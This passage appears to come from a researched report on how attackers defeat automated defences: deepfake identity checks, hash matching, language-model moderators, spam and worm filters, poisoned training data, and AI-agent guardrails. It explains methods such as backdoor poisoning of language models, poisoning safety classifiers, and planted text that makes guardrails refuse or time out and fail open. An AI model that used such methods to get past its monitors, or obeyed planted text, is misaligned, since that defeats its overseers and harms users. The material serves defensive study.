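Voice checks have a similar weakness. A bank that recognises callers by voice receives only sound, so it has even less chance of telling a person from a recording. Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud* reports that criminals can buy deepfake images or cloned voices for as little as $5.

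Injection attacks on identity checks are common, but successful ones are harder to count. Group-IB, a security company, recorded 8,065 attempts against one lender's liveness checks between January and August 2025, or about 33 a day. Biometric Update's report doesn't include the number that succeeded. Entrust, which sells identity checks, says injection attacks rose 40% in a year.

In November 2024, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, said that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, fraudsters had used generated identities to open accounts for moving money. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) warns that fraudsters exploit the fast sign-up at app-based banks and will keep looking for ways around biometric checks, though Europol expects deceiving people to remain easier than defeating the technology.

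The available loss figures do not separate out deepfakes or the evasion of fraud models. Zeng and colleagues put global card fraud losses at $33.4 billion in 2024, and ASIS International puts losses from cyber-enabled fraud in the EU at $64.1 billion in 2025.

Companies can test their checks against these attacks. InsiderPH's *New EU benchmark targets AI threats to KYC systems* describes a European standard, CEN 18099, for testing resistance to injection. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) recommends better detection of injected video and comparing identity signals from several channels. Comparing signals can reveal fraud even when the fake video goes undetected, for example by showing that one phone has opened 46 accounts.

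### Documents submitted with claims

If an insurer or shop uses a language model to handle claims, refunds or disputes, prompt injection becomes possible again, because the claimant supplies the documents the model reads. The evidence for this risk comes from demonstrations with other kinds of agent, such as the AIOps agents that accepted false repairs, not from documented thefts through a claims agent.

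A claimant could hide an instruction in a document or submit a convincing false receipt that might also fool a clerk. In either case, a fixed rule can check the order number, the price and any earlier refund in the shop's own records.

### Payment limits, delays and call-backs

A fixed payment limit still holds when a fraudster has fooled the model. Carminati and colleagues did not test payment limits, but their results suggest why limits help. When the attacker made 20 payments of €2,500, the average loss per victim was about €8,000 with the random forest and €4,000 with the active-learning detector. With five payments of €15,000, the losses were about €25,000 and €37,000, respectively. Part of the increase came from the attacker aiming for €75,000 per victim instead of €50,000, but making more, smaller payments also gave the detectors more chances to flag the theft.

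Slowing payments gives the customer time to notice a theft. If a bank allows €2,500 a day to new recipients and the customer spots the theft after three days, the loss is at most €7,500, however the model scored the payments. The limit also holds up honest customers, who may need to pay a builder or a deposit that day. Exempting recipients the customer has paid before reduces this inconvenience.

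In a call-back, the bank phones the customer on a number it already holds and reads out the amount and recipient. This helps against malware that steals one-time codes or alters a transfer on the customer's own device, both of which Carminati and colleagues describe. It does not help if a fraudster has already persuaded the customer to confirm the payment. Europol reports that criminals use AI to impersonate bank helpdesks, so a customer may expect the call and have an answer ready. A delay can still work, because the customer may have second thoughts or talk to someone else.

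Per-account limits give less protection when fraudsters can get many accounts cheaply. Europol describes a criminal service with 40,000 active SIM cards that customers used to create more than 49 million online accounts. A refund agent that can pay out only €50 per account could still lose €50,000 to someone with 1,000 accounts. A daily limit on the agent's total payments would cap that loss, but if a fraudster used up the limit, honest customers would have to wait for a person to handle their refunds.

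## Content moderation

Someone who deceives a social network's moderation system may want to publish a banned post or get somebody else punished, whereas someone who deceives a bank's fraud model usually wants money.

Platforms use moderation software to match uploads against material that people have already judged unacceptable, classify posts that nobody has judged before, and act on user complaints.

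### Matching uploads against known images

A platform can stop people re-uploading a known abuse image by storing the image's hash, a short code calculated from the file, and comparing it with the hash of each new upload.

A cryptographic hash changes completely when any part of the file changes, so altering one pixel of a banned picture is enough to avoid a match. However, nobody can feasibly make a harmless picture with the same hash as a banned one.

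A perceptual hash gives similar codes to images that look alike, so it can still match a picture that someone has compressed or resized. In older systems, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, engineers designed the calculation by hand. In a learned hash, a trained neural network extracts the features to compare.

In 2021, Apple announced a learned hash called NeuralHash. It was meant to detect child sexual abuse images on people's devices before they uploaded them to iCloud, Apple's storage service. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, describe how it works:

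1. The software shrinks the photo to 360 × 360 pixels.
2. A neural network turns the photo into 128 numbers that describe its features.
3. A fixed table of weights combines those numbers into 96 sums, and each sum becomes a 1 or a 0 depending on its sign.

Two photos have the same hash if all 96 signs agree. Changing the sign of one sum is enough to change the hash, and anyone with a copy of the network can calculate which pixel changes will do that. Apple's software included the network, so Struppek and colleagues could extract it from a Mac. Other people had already used it to make unrelated images with the same hash.

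Struppek and colleagues tried to alter 10,000 ordinary photos so that each had the same hash as one of 20,580 dog pictures, whose hashes stood in for Apple's database. They succeeded with 90.81% of the photos. Many of the altered photos had patches of odd colour, but these were often hard to notice.

Avoiding a match was easier. The researchers changed the hash of every photo, usually with invisible alterations. When they tried to alter as few pixels as possible, they changed the hash of 98% of photos, altering about 21 pixels on average.

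Edits made in an ordinary image editor also changed the hash. Mirroring a photo changed 29% of the hash's bits on average, and rotating it by one degree changed more than 5%. Moderate compression changed about 2%. How much this helps an attacker depends on how many differing bits the system tolerates.

An attacker could make an innocent person look like a criminal by forcing a match, but would first need a hash from the database, which Apple stored on devices only in encrypted form. Struppek and colleagues point out that a criminal could instead calculate hashes from abuse images they already had. A government with access to the database could also spread protest photos altered to force a match and identify the people who saved them.

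Apple planned to report a user only after about 30 matches on their account, followed by a check using a second, different hash calculated on Apple's servers, and then a human review. An attacker with a copy of NeuralHash could not use it to calculate the second hash, and a reviewer would probably recognise a protest photo as harmless. But these checks applied only to photos that NeuralHash had already matched, so they could not catch an abuse image that had evaded it.

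Apple postponed the scheme within about a month and abandoned it in December 2022. Critics had objected to scanning people's own devices as well as to the forced matches.

Unlike a cryptographic hash, a learned hash makes forced matches possible, but it also catches many edited copies. It differs less from hand-designed perceptual hashes, because researchers have found attacks on those too.

Keeping the model secret makes a learned hash harder to evade. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, attacked eight learned hashes. Attackers who knew everything about the system evaded a match 98.6% of the time on average, compared with 20.6% for attackers without access to the model's internals. Apple gave up this protection when it decided to run the hash on customers' devices.

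Sun and colleagues' defence reduced these rates to 11.8% and 1.3%. It compares many slightly noisy versions of the two images and takes the majority result. It also makes an invisible change to each reference image before publication, so that later copies are harder to alter enough to avoid a match. This step suits a photographer protecting new work better than a platform looking for abuse images that already circulate, because criminals have the unmodified originals. Sun and colleagues checked that unrelated images still rarely matched by accident, but did not test matches forced by an attacker.

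### Rewording a post until it passes

Matching can't find new material, so platforms also use classifiers. An early example is Perspective, a tool from Google and its sister company Jigsaw that scores how "toxic" a comment is. Its developers collected millions of comments and had panels of ten people rate them.

*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini et al., 2017) showed that small changes to an abusive phrase, such as a misspelling, could sharply lower its toxicity score. Perspective could also show commenters their score as they typed, which would help someone adjust an insult until it passed. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) found no significant improvement since then, and notes that Google advised against using the tool for automated moderation because of its errors.

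Language models understand far more than Perspective did, but persistent rewording still gets past them. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) started with 5,002 real posts from Chinese platforms that had escaped moderation until users reported them. The posts included scams, pornography, spam and abuse, disguised with tricks such as sound-alike words, split characters and coded expressions.

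The researchers sorted the posts into 229 groups with similar meanings and tricks. Over twelve rounds, a language model wrote a rewording strategy for each group, tested it on the moderator, studied the failures and tried to improve it. A rewrite counted as a success only if it passed the moderator and another model judged that people would still recognise the harmful meaning.

The rewrites succeeded against seven leading models 80.3% of the time on average. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, but each let through about 73% of them. The success rate was lowest for abuse (62.5%) and highest for pornography (91.7%). Most of the improvement came in the early rounds, so an attacker may not need all twelve.

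Training models on past moderation decisions did not stop attacks from succeeding. Jian and colleagues tested three small models before and after this training. The attack success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% against one model and rose slightly against the other two.

These figures probably overstate how much harmful material would get through on a real platform. The starting posts had already got past one moderation system, and the simulated attacker could fail repeatedly without losing an account. People who checked a sample of the rewrites that had passed agreed that 83.8% of those counted as successes still had a harmful meaning, although the automatic judge also missed some harmful ones. Jian and colleagues did not measure how often the models blocked harmless posts, so the results don't show which model would moderate best.

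Rewording can also evade moderation that doesn't use AI. Split characters and sound-alike words can defeat a list of banned words, and coded language can confuse a human reviewer who doesn't know the code. The study shows that language models are easy to evade, but it did not test word lists or human reviewers, so it does not show whether the models are easier to evade than the methods they replaced.

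### Instructions and false feedback

A language-model moderator adds the risk of prompt injection, because it reads text from the people it judges. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (2026) describes two versions of this attack on bot-detection models. An account can include a request not to be classified as a bot, or text designed to make the model refuse to answer. The second version works only if the platform treats a refusal as a pass. It resembles the npm malware that made AI scanners refuse to analyse the malware. The direct request may have little effect, since similar commands changed no labels in Pandey and Bhujang's tests on security logs.

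False arguments seem more dangerous. On some platforms, a model judges a post, a human reviewer comments on the judgment, and the model decides again. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the reviewer's comment is dishonest. Every comment supported the wrong answer, for example by excusing a hateful post as humour or claiming that a harmless one contained coded prejudice. Some comments merely disagreed with the model, while others gave a false reason, proposed a different standard for hate speech, or did both.

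The table shows the models' accuracy on one set of social media posts, with hateful and harmless posts each counting for half of the score.

| Model | Before feedback | After simple disagreement | After the most damaging feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 81% | 63% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 85% | 65% | 44% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 78% | 74% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 52% | 22% |

Guessing would score 50%, so three of the four models ended up worse than chance. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5 were almost equally accurate before the feedback, but the most damaging feedback lowered Gemini-2.5's accuracy by about twice as many percentage points as GPT-5.1's.

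Most of the models were easier to persuade that harmless posts were hateful than that hateful posts were harmless. On a second set of posts, the most damaging feedback reduced GPT-5.1's accuracy from 77% to 45% on harmless posts and from 76% to 61% on hateful ones. Asking GPT-5.1 to reconsider, without arguing for either answer, lowered its accuracy further. Instructions to be wary of false feedback helped but did not solve the problem.

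The attack requires a dishonest reviewer or access to a reviewer's account. If a platform also showed the model users' complaints and appeals, anyone could try similar arguments. Lu and colleagues did not test this. A platform could reduce the risk by having the model judge the post before receiving the complaint, then sending the case to a person if the complaint changes the model's answer.

### Turning enforcement against a victim

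Many platforms record a "strike" against an account when they find a violation, and close the account after enough strikes. The rule for closure is fixed, but the decision to add a strike may come from a model, a person or automated processing of complaints.

Like the firewall rules described earlier, a strike system adds points until the total reaches a threshold. But an attacker's web request to the firewall can only add points against the attacker, while a false complaint adds them against someone else.

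Suppose a platform closes an account after three strikes and wrongly accepts 5% of false complaints. If it judges each complaint independently, someone who receives three false complaints has a 1 in 8,000 chance of losing the account. If an attacker files 100, the chance rises to 88%. An error rate that seems low for ordinary disputes can therefore let a determined attacker get an account closed.

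Meisner (2023), in *The weaponization of platform governance*, studied this kind of "mass reporting" as a form of harassment against people who make a living on social media. Mass reporting is also a business. AlgorithmWatch's *The Insta-mafia* found reporting tools that needed no special skills and could usually run on a smartphone. ProPublica described a man who sold Instagram bans and advertised software for filing false reports. He said he could also alter a verified account to look like his target's, then report the target as the impostor. This might fool a human reviewer as well as a model.

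False copyright complaints are especially well documented. In summer 2026, YouTube removed the channel of Monitori, a Georgian news outlet, after three accounts claimed that its videos infringed their copyright. The videos' subjects included sanctioned judges and the handbags of a politician's wife. In OCCRP's *‘I terminated this channel’* (2026), a man who said he had filed the claims told a reporter that his "agency" charged $3,000 to $5,000 for such work. He offered to withdraw the complaints for $380 per video. YouTube restored the channel. A few days later, Facebook removed Monitori's page over another false claim, then restored it after Monitori objected.

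Other attackers demand money from the victim. According to Malwarebytes' *Copyright scammers get Instagram accounts suspended and demand payment* (2026), the owner of a history account paid $50 in cryptocurrency to end a series of false claims, and the scammers immediately targeted him again. The News International's *Instagram creators hit by new fake copyright strike scam* (2026) reports that one victim who paid $50 had more than 1.5 million followers. SFLC.in's *False Copyright Strikes on Meta Platforms* (2026) describes similar complaints that creators in India have taken to the Delhi High Court. In one Indian case, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, admitted that 13 strikes against a user were fraudulent.

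The copyright cases are evidence about automatic enforcement more than about AI. Malwarebytes says the scam works because Meta processes complaints automatically without checking who files them. Replacing a learned model with a fixed rule would not help if the rule also accepted every claim. A human reviewer could ask for proof of ownership, but Alberto Fittarelli of the research group Citizen Lab told OCCRP that attackers can create backdated websites to support a false claim.

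A case in Bangladesh may involve AI more directly. In May 2026, five journalists and activists lost their Facebook accounts shortly after strangers sent them messages and then withdrew the messages. Meta accused three of the five of sexual solicitation and one of human exploitation. Dismislab's *Send. Unsent. Suspended* found about a dozen online videos that claimed to show how to get accounts suspended this way. A political network claimed responsibility for a wider campaign of suspensions, but Dismislab could not verify the claim.

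Two months earlier, Meta had announced wider use of AI to enforce its rules, including those on sexual solicitation. But Dismislab could not establish whether AI made the decisions in these five cases, and Meta did not answer its questions. There is stronger evidence that someone induced the bans than that a learned model was at fault.

### Wrongful bans without an attacker

Most complaints about wrongful bans are weaker evidence of an attack. In 2025, tens of thousands of people said Meta had wrongly closed their accounts. Meta had often accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. More than 500 contacted the BBC, according to its article *Angry, confused and worried about police*. The errors may have been widespread, but nothing in the BBC's account suggests that an adversary caused them. The same is true of Meta's automated removal of a post by India's prime minister,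 Narendra Modi.

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, received over 750 eligible public comments when it considered its first case about a permanent ban. The Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) reports that most came from users who did not understand why they had lost their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said they could not appeal, or believed that software had also decided their appeal. Some said strangers had taken over their accounts before the ban, in which case an outsider caused the violation, whether or not the aim was a ban.

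The comments can't show how common wrongful bans are, because people with a grievance were more likely to write. The Board wants platforms to publish detailed figures on account bans. Figures on successful appeals would give a better idea of the number of errors, but platforms would also have to record why each error happened to separate induced bans from ordinary mistakes. Signs of an attack could include a burst of complaints from new accounts, or one complainant targeting many unrelated users.

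Appeals also take time to restore an account. One of the Bangladeshi journalists, Zyma Islam, lost her account again on 30 June, after another message from the same profile, and did not recover it until 10 July. Ten days may be enough for an attacker who wants to silence a journalist during an election.

### The case for automation

Platforms receive far more material than people can check. Struppek and colleagues note that the main US clearing house for missing and exploited children received over 21 million reports of online child sexual exploitation in 2020, 28% more than the year before. Automated matching can also recognise a known abuse image without making another person look at it.

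Slow review harms people too. In the case before the Oversight Board, an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta did not review either threat promptly, and acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. The Board agreed with the eventual ban but criticised the delay. A classifier could have protected her sooner by flagging the pictures when they appeared.

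Meta is giving AI more of its content moderation. In March 2026 it announced that it would rely less on outside moderators, and Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company was testing tools built on large language models. Meta argues that AI is better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content, according to EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale*.

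Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that in early tests, one system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which any review team had caught. Another found more than twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as people did, and its mistake rate was over 60% lower. Meta also says its new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, while it previously covered about 80 languages.

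When AI removes more posts than human reviewers did, wrongful removals may fall by less than the mistake rate does. Suppose reviewers remove 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. If AI correctly removes twice as many posts and only 4% of its removals are wrong, it removes 18,750 posts, 750 of them wrongly. The mistake rate falls by 60%, but the number of wrongful removals falls by only 25%. If attackers could induce 250 more wrongful removals, the total would return to 1,000. Meta does not say how it defines the mistake rate or whether its tests included people trying to trigger false removals.

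Meta says people will still make the final decision when users appeal the loss of an account. That protects victims only if they can reach a person, and many of the Board's commenters said they could not.

Meta could also verify the complainant in a copyright case before suspending anyone. This would leave some stolen videos online for longer, but make false claims harder to use for extortion. Waiting is much harder to justify for death threats or child abuse images. For those, a platform can hide the post immediately and let a person decide whether to close the account, so that the victim of a false report loses one post instead of years of work.

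## Poisoned training data, forced false alarms and overload

When someone rewords a post to get it past a moderation model, the model still works as well as before on everyone else's posts. Some attacks do more lasting damage by corrupting what a detector learns, making it reject honest users, or keeping it so busy that it can't do its job. Many of them target what Barreno and colleagues call availability, so the people the detector is meant to protect are often the first to suffer.

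### Teaching a spam filter to distrust ordinary words

The spam filter that Nelson and colleagues attacked, SpamBayes, learns how suspicious each word is by comparing how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail:

score = share of spam with the word ÷ (share of spam with the word + share of legitimate mail with the word)

The filter then combines the scores of a message's most telling words and labels the message spam, legitimate or unsure.

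Suppose "invoice" appears in 50 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 5 of 5,000 spam messages. Its spam score is 0.09, so the filter treats it as evidence that a message is legitimate. An attacker sends 101 emails filled with everyday words, including "invoice". The organisation correctly labels them as spam and retrains the filter. The word's score rises to 0.68, so the filter now treats it as evidence of spam, even in real invoices.

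In the experiment, 101 such emails in a training set of about 10,000 made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. These emails were 1% of the messages but held a much larger share of the words. When attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the other mail combined, so a check on message length might have exposed them.

Nelson and colleagues also tested an attack on particular messages, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker fills spam with words that the bid will probably contain. With 300 attack emails and 30% of the words guessed correctly, the filter classified 60% of the 20 target messages differently.

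One defence trained a small filter with and without each new message, and rejected the message if it made the filter much worse. It caught every email from the broad attack without rejecting any of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not recognise emails aimed at a particular bid, because the damage appears only when the bid arrives. Another defence adjusted the filter's thresholds to suit the poisoned data. It kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder but labelled almost all spam "unsure", which left users to sort it themselves.

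Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a partial precedent, a 2004 experiment in which common English words in spam lowered a filter's precision.

### Misleading automatic worm signatures

A worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from one computer to another. Defenders can block it with a signature, a pattern that appears in the worm's traffic but not in normal traffic. Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) explain in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* that software needs to write signatures automatically because attackers may exploit a flaw soon after its discovery.

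Newsome, Karp and Song showed in *Paragraph* (2006) how a worm's author could mislead Polygraph, a system that learned such signatures. One version of Polygraph looked for pieces of text that every captured copy of the worm had in common, and blocked traffic that contained all of them. The attack works as follows:

1. The author adds 400 meaningless pieces of text to every copy of the worm.
2. Polygraph includes all 400 in its signature, along with the pieces the worm really needs.
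3. The author leaves one meaningless piece out of new copies, which no longer match the signature.
4. Polygraph captures a new copy and corrects the signature, and the author leaves out another piece.

Newsome and colleagues modelled a worm that could infect a million computers. Without the trick, the worm infected 4,990 before Polygraph had a correct signature. The trick raised that number to 330,000, even though the model assumed that every computer received each new signature instantly.

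An author who can't tell when the signature changes can instead include each meaningless piece at random, with probability p. If there are α pieces and Polygraph has captured s copies, the signature misses this share of new copies:

F = 1 − p^(α × p^s)

Here α × p^s is the expected number of meaningless pieces shared by all s captured copies, and a new copy must contain all of them to match the signature. With 400 pieces and p = 0.995, the signature still misses about 52% of copies after Polygraph has captured 200.

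Another version of Polygraph scored the evidence instead of requiring every piece, which defeated both tricks. But an attacker could pick a kind of innocent request to have blocked and put text from it into the worm, so that those requests looked more like the worm than the worm itself did. The defender then had to choose between blocking the innocent requests and missing every copy of the worm, and collecting more samples didn't help.

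All of these attacks work even when every label is correct, so careful labelling does not prevent them. Newsome and colleagues suggest analysing which parts of a sample matter to the attack. A human expert could do that, but the worm would keep spreading in the meantime.

### Harmless files made to look malicious

Antivirus companies learn from one another as well as from attackers. In August 2015, Reuters reported that two anonymous former employees of Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, had accused it of exploiting this to sabotage rivals. The alleged targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast, according to the report, which iTnews carried as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*. The former employees said staff had added malicious code to copies of common, harmless files and sent them anonymously to VirusTotal, which shares suspicious files with security companies. A rival's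 software that flagged the altered copy might also flag the original and disable it on customers' computers.

Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false" and said that an unknown attacker had done the same thing to it in 2012. But it acknowledged uploading 20 harmless files to VirusTotal in a public experiment in 2010 to show that companies were copying verdicts without examining the files. Reuters reports that there were 10 files and that as many as 14 companies declared them dangerous within a week and a half.

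Boris Sharov, head of the rival company Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company had run a similar test. It sent slightly modified files to a testing laboratory and said they were clean. Seven products flagged them at first, and a week later half of the products did. Sharov questioned the timing of the anonymous accusations and was not convinced that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked anyone.

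The evidence that someone carried out such attacks is better. In March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus program quarantined harmless printer code because it closely resembled a doctored copy that Microsoft had judged malicious. Microsoft's team later found thousands more harmless files that someone had altered. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident, and an Avast executive suspected that malware writers were responsible.

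These cases don't depend on machine learning. A fixed rule that blocks whatever several competitors block would have spread the same errors. AVG said the false samples, which had arrived in waves for about four years, stopped after it added filters for them and improved its detection engine.

### Poisoning language models

The effect of the spam attack depends on the attacker's share of the training mail. If the organisation trained on ten times as much mail, the attacker would need about ten times as many emails to raise a word's score by the same amount. The number of planted events needed to move Barreno and colleagues' intrusion detector grows in the same way.

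For large language models, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They planted documents that taught a model to write gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase, a hidden response called a backdoor. At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data.

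The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. Here the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) argues that fine-tuning is easier to attack because the datasets are smaller. A SOC that fine-tunes a triage model on its own past logs, for example, trains it on text that attackers wrote.

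If a backdoor made a triage model label events harmless, an attacker could set it off by putting the trigger in a username. Souly and colleagues did not test this kind of backdoor, and a model that suddenly wrote gibberish would be much easier to notice than one that missed a few attacks.

It is unclear how well further training on clean data removes a backdoor. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* describes it as insufficient. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened a backdoor, and that the speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

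Clean data can make poisoning worse. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on examples of bad behaviour paired with an unusual prompt. Before training, 4.3% of the model's responses to that prompt were misaligned (at odds with how its developers would want it to behave). Training on the bad examples alone raised this to 6.7%, while training on a mix of 20% bad and 80% clean examples raised it to 15.7%. The model trained on the mix gave misaligned responses to a normal prompt only 4.5% of the time. A developer who checked a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone could therefore conclude that it was almost harmless.

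### Detectors that keep retraining

Malware detectors become less accurate as malware changes. *Trident* (2026) describes the usual remedy, in which experts label new samples, add them to the training data and retrain the detector. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) explains that labelling is slow because it takes expert analysis or lengthy sandbox tests, so defenders label only the samples that seem most informative. It adds that researchers developing methods for continually updating detectors have not considered how well the updated detectors resist attack.

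*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) describes how the researchers poisoned a detector through its retraining data. They added the same unusual features to many harmless programs, which the defender correctly labelled harmless and used for retraining. The detector could then learn to treat those features as a sign of safety, and the attacker could add them to malware.

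On Windows files, 100 poisoned programs were enough for 87% to 100% of the altered malware to pass, depending on which of three models the attacker had used to choose the features. The features also disguised malware from an unpoisoned detector, so poisoning doesn't account for all of the evasion. The table compares the two detectors, with ranges covering the three models.

| Files and size of the alteration | Malware that passed without poisoning | Malware that passed with poisoning |
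|---|---|---|
| Windows, small | 78–79% | 74–86% |
| Windows, large | 96–100% | 91–100% |
| Android, small | 71–72% | 87–88% |
| Android, large | 95–99% | Over 99% |

The figures with poisoning are for 1,000 Windows programs or 4,000 Android apps. Poisoning gave the attacker a clear gain of about 15 percentage points when the Android malware was altered only slightly. On Windows, the attacker could have done about as well by disguising the malware without poisoning the training data.

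Yang and colleagues then added a second model, which picked out the 500 files that least resembled the training data, from about 6,200 in the test month, for a person to inspect. Malware now had to fool the first model without looking unusual to the second. In several versions of this test, adding more poisoned programs made the attack less successful. One type of second model learned to tell the many poisoned programs apart by placing them further from typical harmless programs, which made malware with the same features stand out.

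The researchers assumed that the human reviewers never made a mistake, which favours the defender. They also assumed that every new file used for retraining came from the attacker, which favours the attacker.

Companies also retrain the classifiers that protect language models. In a defence called rapid response, a developer who discovers a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules) has another model write many variations of it, then retrains a safety classifier on them. *Rapid Poison* (2026) tested an attack on this process, with Meta's Llama Guard 4 as the classifier. Poisoning 1% of the data made the classifier reject almost all harmless questions written in one chosen format, with little effect on other formats. A general accuracy test could miss this, as it could miss the spam attack on a competitor's bid.

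### Making a safeguard reject honest users

Nelson and colleagues describe an early attack of this kind, in which Chung and Mok targeted Autograph, a system that wrote blocking rules from the traffic of suspicious computers. The attacker's computer first behaved suspiciously, then sent requests that looked like those of ordinary visitors. Autograph wrote rules against these requests and so blocked the ordinary visitors too.

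*LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025; first posted in October 2024) describes a similar attack on the safeguards of language models. Many programs insert a user's request into a prompt template before sending it to a model. When the researchers added a short piece of text to the template, the safeguard rejected the user's legitimate requests.

An attacker who knew the internal workings of Llama Guard 3 could make it reject over 97% of legitimate requests by adding text to them. Without that knowledge, the attacker could get about 85% rejected when the text came at the start or end of the request. GPT-4o was much harder to mislead and rejected less than 16%. Text prepared for Llama Guard 3 also made Llama Guard 2 reject 66% of requests, but GPT-4o rejected under 1%.

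Both defences that Zhang and colleagues tested reduced the attack's success, but they also damaged the safeguard's normal work, so it caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and rejected over 10% of harmless ones.

The attacker must be able to change the victim's template, perhaps through a software flaw or by tricking the user into installing a bad one. Someone with that access could often stop the program from working altogether, but causing refusals is less conspicuous because the user sees what looks like an overcautious safeguard. A keyword filter would have a similar weakness, since an attacker could put a banned word in the template. But a person reading the template might notice that word, whereas the attack on Llama Guard 3 still worked 98% of the time when it was barred from using a list of toxic words.

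Later attacks don't require access to the victim's settings. The npm malware described earlier triggered refusals with text in its own code. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text in the files of software projects that a coding agent was working on. The agent rated the risk of each action before taking it. The planted text sometimes made it rate legitimate actions high-risk, which it never did otherwise. Such a rating would block the work. The researchers do not say how often this happened.

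The attacker can now cause false alarms for anyone whose agent reads a public web page or shared file. This resembles filing false reports against a social media account, except that the attacker doesn't need to know who the victims are.

### Keeping a guardrail busy

Zhou and colleagues mainly studied a different problem, the time a guardrail takes. Many AI agents now have to wait for a language model to check each action before they carry it out. The model reads the proposed action and what the agent has seen so far, reasons about the risks and gives a verdict.

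Planted text made eight models reason for 13 to 63 times as long as usual. Six older methods of slowing down language models increased the length by no more than 20% when tested on one of these guardrails. The researchers then tried the attack on complete agents:

- In a group of agents that pass messages to each other, one check took over 12 minutes, 148 times as long as normal.
- On a shopping site, an agent took 131 times as long to complete a checkout.
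- In a software project, text in the introductory file could raise the time spent on checks from about 138 seconds to 59 minutes for a single task.

The first two figures are the worst cases. The channel that produced the 148-fold delay averaged an 8-fold delay across all tests. The effect also varied by subject, with averages of 12 times as many tokens for healthcare tasks and 1.3 times as many for legal ones.

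A text planted in a software project can slow the agent of every developer who works there until someone removes the text. When several agents shared a guardrail, one poisoned document cut the work they completed by 23%, and agents that had never read the document waited about two minutes for their turn.

Flooding a SOC with alerts has a similar effect, but in the simulation described earlier, the attacker needed a larger budget than the defender's to create a serious backlog. The attack on guardrails needs only one document, and the defender pays for the extra reasoning. Limiting how many requests each sender can make is a common protection against floods, but it doesn't help much when the victim's own agent fetches the document.

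A keyword filter would not have this weakness, because its running time depends on the text's length and hardly at all on the text's meaning. A person could waste time on a confusing document, but would probably give up or ask a colleague long before spending 60 times as long as usual.

### What happens when time runs out

The obvious solution is a time limit, but the defender then has to decide whether to allow or block any action the guardrail hasn't finished checking. Zhou and colleagues tested both options on ten shopping tasks, with a 30-second limit per check.

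| Condition | Tasks completed | Checks that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| Attack, unfinished checks allow the action (fail-open) | 6 of 10 | 17 |
| Attack, unfinished checks block the action (fail-closed) | 3 of 10 | 34 |

When the system failed open, the agent filled in payment details and submitted an order after ten of its eleven checks had timed out. The user had asked for this order, so no harm was done, but the guardrail would not have stopped a fraudulent one. In the test with several agents, an exhausted guardrail let through malicious content that it would normally have blocked, though the researchers give no rate.

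When the system failed closed, it blocked 34 of 55 actions. The attacker had stopped much of the agent's work without causing the guardrail to make any wrong judgments. With only ten tasks, the differences in the number completed could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the number of blocked actions.

An attacker can still cause delay within a time limit. Each check on the shopping site normally took 1.3 seconds, so a task with 20 actions involved about 26 seconds of checking. If every check ran to the 30-second limit, checking the same task would take ten minutes. A shorter limit would reduce the delay but cut off more checks that legitimately need the time.

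Cloudflare's "fail stale" approach doesn't work here, because one action can be safe and the next one dangerous. A company could instead fail closed for payments and fail open for low-risk actions such as opening a page. An attacker could still block purchases but not get one through unchecked. Sending unfinished checks to a human reviewer would maintain both protection and service, as long as there weren't too many. At the rate in the fail-closed test, the reviewer would get more than three per task, so the attacker could overload the reviewer instead.

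Zhou and colleagues found other defences weak too. A prompt-injection detector rated the planted text almost certainly safe. The researchers also argue that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow the text more faithfully, but the results are mixed. On the shopping site, the attack slowed GPT-4o-mini 28-fold but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 only 7-fold. Reasoning models take longer to begin with, however, so a smaller multiple can still mean a long wait.

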